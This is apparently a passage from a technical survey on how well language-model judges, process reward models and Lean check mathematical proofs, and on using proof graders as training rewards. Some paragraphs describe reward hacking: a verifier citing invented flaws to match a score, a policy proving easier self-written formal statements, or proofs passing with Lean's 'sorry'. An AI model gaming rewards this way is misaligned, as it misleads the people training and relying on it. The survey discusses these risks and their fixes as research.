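| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 80.0% | 48.4% | 41.5 | 26.0 |

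Of the 29 models tested, 23 were critics and 6 were PRMs. All but one of the critics accepted at least 88% of correct steps, but the share of wrong steps they flagged ranged from 10% to 79%. Weak judges often accepted claims that lacked enough support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then used it as a general identity. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open critic, accepted the step.

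Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task here. That is still better than random guessing. A guesser that answered "no error" half the time and otherwise picked one of about nine steps at random would have an F1 of about 10. Pandit and colleagues describe the PRM's score as worse than random because they assume guessing would score 50, which ignores the need to pick the right step. The PRM's score is imprecise because its published percentages are consistent only with a sample of 100 solutions, 18 of them correct. The team probably used the other 100 to set the PRM's threshold.

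The prompt affects the results too. When critics labelled every step and the team took the first step each critic rejected as its answer, first-error F1 rose from 52.5 to 62.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 45.2 to 33.6 for Seed-OSS-36B.

Pandit and colleagues also found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that verifying is easier than solving. But this is a low bar, because a judge that accepts every step already matches the share of steps written correctly. A judge exceeds that share if it rejects more incorrect steps than correct ones.

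### Rejecting a proof when any check reports an error

Since missed errors are the main weakness, one remedy is to check a proof several times and reject it if any check reports an error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, call this pessimistic verification and test three versions. The simple version repeats the same check of the whole proof. The vertical version divides the proof into short passages and checks each one separately. The progressive version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops when it finds an error.

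Suppose one check finds the error in a flawed proof with probability d and wrongly reports an error in a correct proof with probability e. With n independent checks, the method rejects

- a flawed proof with probability 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ,
- a correct proof with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

The table is for a subtle error with d = 0.30, e = 0.05 and seven checks. The last column is calculated on the assumption that a fifth of the proofs are correct.

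| Rule for rejecting a proof | Flawed proofs rejected | Correct proofs rejected | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check reports an error | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| At least four of seven do | 13% | Under 0.1% | 22% |
| At least two of seven do | 67% | 4% | 42% |
| Any of seven does | 92% | 30% | 68% |

Most checks miss a subtle error, so majority voting makes it even harder to catch. This fits experiments by Huang and colleagues, where majority voting barely changed performance and the pessimistic rule improved it. On Hard2Verify, combining up to 16 quick judgements from gpt-oss-20B by majority vote did not help either, but giving the model more time to reason raised its step-level F1 from 59.7 to 70.9.

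Repeated checks of the same proof are not independent. On a set of 1,000 graded olympiad proofs, a single check by GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of correct proofs and, judging from its F1, rejected about 66% of flawed ones. Seven independent checks with these rates would reject nearly every flawed proof but accept only 55% of correct ones. Progressive verification with up to seven checks rejected 81.6% of flawed proofs and accepted 85.0% of correct ones. Repeated checks evidently tend to miss the same errors and accept the same correct proofs, so they catch fewer flawed proofs and reject fewer correct ones than independent checks would.

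Some of the apparent false rejections were label errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that experts had given full marks but GPT-5 had rejected, and found critical errors in 9 and minor errors in another 9. Only 2 of the rejections were baseless, compared with 18 of 20 rejections by the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They conclude that these benchmarks are no longer reliable for the strongest models. But they focused on rejected proofs that were labeled correct in the benchmark, so their review cannot show how many label errors raised the models' scores.

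Pessimistic checking also rejects proofs over small faults. If a single check flags "exactly one" in the divisibility proof, the proof is rejected, although changing two words would repair it. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) looked for a less severe rule. They found 12 prompts that together led gpt-oss-120B to identify at least 135 of 140 errors, but individual prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. They then built a different set of 12 checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight. On one set of olympiad proofs, this raised the average of Qwen3.5-35B's accuracies on correct and flawed proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%. The new method used 12 calls instead of one, so extra compute may explain some of the gain.

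### How well graders agree with experts

The 1,000 proofs in the GPT-5-mini experiment come from IMO-GradingBench, which Luong and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. Experts had graded each proof from 0 to 7. The grader being tested sees only the problem and the proof, and classifies the proof as correct, almost correct, partially correct or incorrect. The classes are roughly equal in size, so random guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

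OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, at 54.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 44.3%. Accuracy counts confusing "correct" with "almost correct" the same as confusing "correct" with "incorrect", so Luong and colleagues also report the mean absolute error in marks, as a percentage of the maximum. Gemini Deep Think had the lowest error, 18.4%, although its accuracy was only 50.2%. Even a perfect classifier would have an error of 3.9%, because four classes cannot reproduce all eight possible marks. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) adds a measure of bias, the average of the model's grade minus the expert's, which separates generous graders from harsh ones.

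Gemini 2.5 Pro looked far better in another test by the same team, in which it graded proofs by 14 public models using a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average grades for the models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. For 170 internal systems, the correlation on advanced problems was 0.87. Luong and colleagues attribute the better results than on IMO-GradingBench to the extra information and to averaging. Averaging over 30 problems reduces independent grading errors by a factor of about 5.5, so a grader can rank models well even if it often misgrades individual proofs.

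A high correlation between average grades is weak evidence that a grader is safe to train against, because the training reward depends on the grade of each proof. As with answer verifiers, the main danger is systematic error. Luong and colleagues found that their grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and penalized correct but unconventional proofs.

Systematic errors can also vary by subject. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests graders on university-level proofs, found that differences in leniency between mathematical domains mattered much more than graders favouring solutions from their own model family. GRPO compares proofs of the same problem, so a constant bonus for one domain would cancel out, but leniency that gives flawed proofs the same grade as correct ones would not.

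### Proof graders as training rewards

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to verify proofs and then used it as the reward model for a proof-writing policy. Experts scored each proof in an initial set 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had fatal flaws. The verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's.

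A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing a flaw that does not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgement. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same. The quality result is not an independent test, because the meta-verifier also supplied part of the training reward.

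The policy has to grade its own proof as well. Apart from a formatting check, its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-evaluation score.

The self-evaluation score depends on agreement with the verifier and on the quality of the analysis. Suppose the policy writes the divisibility proof above and the verifier scores it 0.5. If the policy also scores it 0.5 and describes the error accurately, it earns 0.38 for the proof and 0.24 for the self-evaluation, a total reward of 0.62. If it rates the proof as perfect, the reward is at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. A correct proof with an accurate self-evaluation earns 1.

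To label new proofs without experts, the team checked each proof repeatedly and used meta-verification, counting a reported error only if most meta-checks confirmed it. In the earlier example, if the meta-checks confirm 90% of real errors and 20% of invented ones, d falls from 0.30 to 0.27 and e from 0.05 to 0.01. Seven checks then reject 89% of flawed proofs and 7% of correct ones, compared with 92% and 30% without meta-verification. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

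DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Experts graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the verifier the model was trained against. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems is weaker evidence, because that verifier was the judge.

The contest results also relied on a large search, which started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and stopped early if a proof passed every check. If each check has only a 5% chance of finding the error in a flawed proof, that proof has about a 4% chance of passing all 64, and the search can generate hundreds of new proofs per round. Proofs that pass every check therefore still need expert grading.

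In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose model, gpt-oss-20B, to grade proofs from 0 to 7, using marking schemes that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for each of about 5,000 problems. They chose gpt-oss-20B because it was faster than gpt-oss-120B and performed nearly as well. This is consistent with Hard2Verify results, where the two models are almost equal at judging whole solutions, although the smaller one is much worse at finding the first error. During reinforcement learning, the training reward and the policy's scores on two proof benchmarks all rose. The final 4-billion-parameter policy earned 40% of the marks on IMO-ProofBench, the proof set from Luong and colleagues, and 57% when it could refine its work over a much longer search.

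Both projects show that training with an imperfect grader can improve a proof writer, but neither isolates the effect of grading accuracy. Shao and colleagues do not report their verifier's accuracy or compare policies trained with better and worse verifiers. A direct test would be to train the same policy separately with several graders of known accuracy and have experts grade the resulting proofs.

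The closest evidence comes from using graders to guide proof revision, without any training. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions to the 2025 IMO problems until they passed verification. It scored 13 of 42 points with no verification, 17 with 12 repeated checks and 22 with progressive verification, which had also performed better on the grading benchmarks. However, 7 of the 9 points gained with progressive verification came from one problem, and their table gives only one result per method. The gain also took nearly eight times as many tokens.

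### What a formal proof checker guarantees

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from the stated assumptions and the rules of its logic. It would reject step 2 of the divisibility proof until the author replaced "exactly one" with a true claim. Lean also reports where a proof fails, so it can provide step-level feedback as well as a reward for the complete proof.

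Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. If someone translates "every integer n" as "every natural number n", Lean will accept a proof that does not cover negative integers. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything can be proved from them. A policy that writes its own formal statements could learn to earn the reward by proving easier ones. Choosing the statements before training and keeping them fixed prevents this, but a person or a model still has to check the translation, which is usually less work than checking a long proof. The reward program must also reject proofs that contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument, because such proofs compile with only a warning.

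Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its formal systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO, scoring 28 points, enough for a silver medal. Shao and colleagues cite Seed-Prover, a later formal system that solved five of six in 2025.

A common objection to formal verification is the amount of compute it needs. Huang and colleagues cite a formal system that needs, on average, hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens for one Putnam problem. But they also estimate that DeepSeekMath-V2's informal search needs at least thousands of calls for one IMO-level problem, so informal checking does not always use less compute. They add that formal provers still perform much worse than natural-language ones, but they base this on a comparison from June 2025, and newer systems may have changed the result.

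### Whether learned judges remain necessary

Those who favour specialized judges argue that general models are too unreliable. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs, uses a specialized verifier because general judges are still sensitive to the prompt and the framing of the task. Naik and colleagues found the same sensitivity even in strong models. GPT-5.2 lost 27.3% in accuracy under a strict step-by-step prompt. In *LemmaBench* (2026), which covers research-level lemmas, human experts confirmed only 67–83% of the proofs a model had accepted. Requiring the model to approve every step did not solve the problem, because it then rejected proofs over imprecisions that people would ignore.

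The opposing view is that general models already have most of the necessary ability and need better prompts or more time. In support of this, Naik and colleagues used a set of prompts to bring Qwen3.5-35B close to much larger models without further training. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which covers research-level theoretical computer science, also uses general models as judges. One of its authors reviewed 10 proofs that GPT-5.5 wrote and the judges accepted, and found all of them correct. With so small a sample, the true share of accepted proofs that are correct could still be as low as about 70%.

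The evidence favours replacing conventional PRMs with general-purpose language models. On Hard2Verify, the best PRM scored 37.3 at finding the first error, while gpt-oss-120B scored 60.6 and GPT-5 scored 69.7 without task-specific training. These PRMs learned mostly from easier problems, so newer training data might narrow the gap. Their remaining advantage is speed, which matters when a search must score thousands of partial solutions.

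The case against specialized training of reasoning models is much weaker. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier is a reasoning model trained on expert grades, and no published comparison shows how well its base model would have done with good prompts and the same compute. Formal checking could make both kinds of judge unnecessary for problems that translate reliably into Lean. Written explanations would still need a judge, because they can contain errors even when a separate formal proof is correct.
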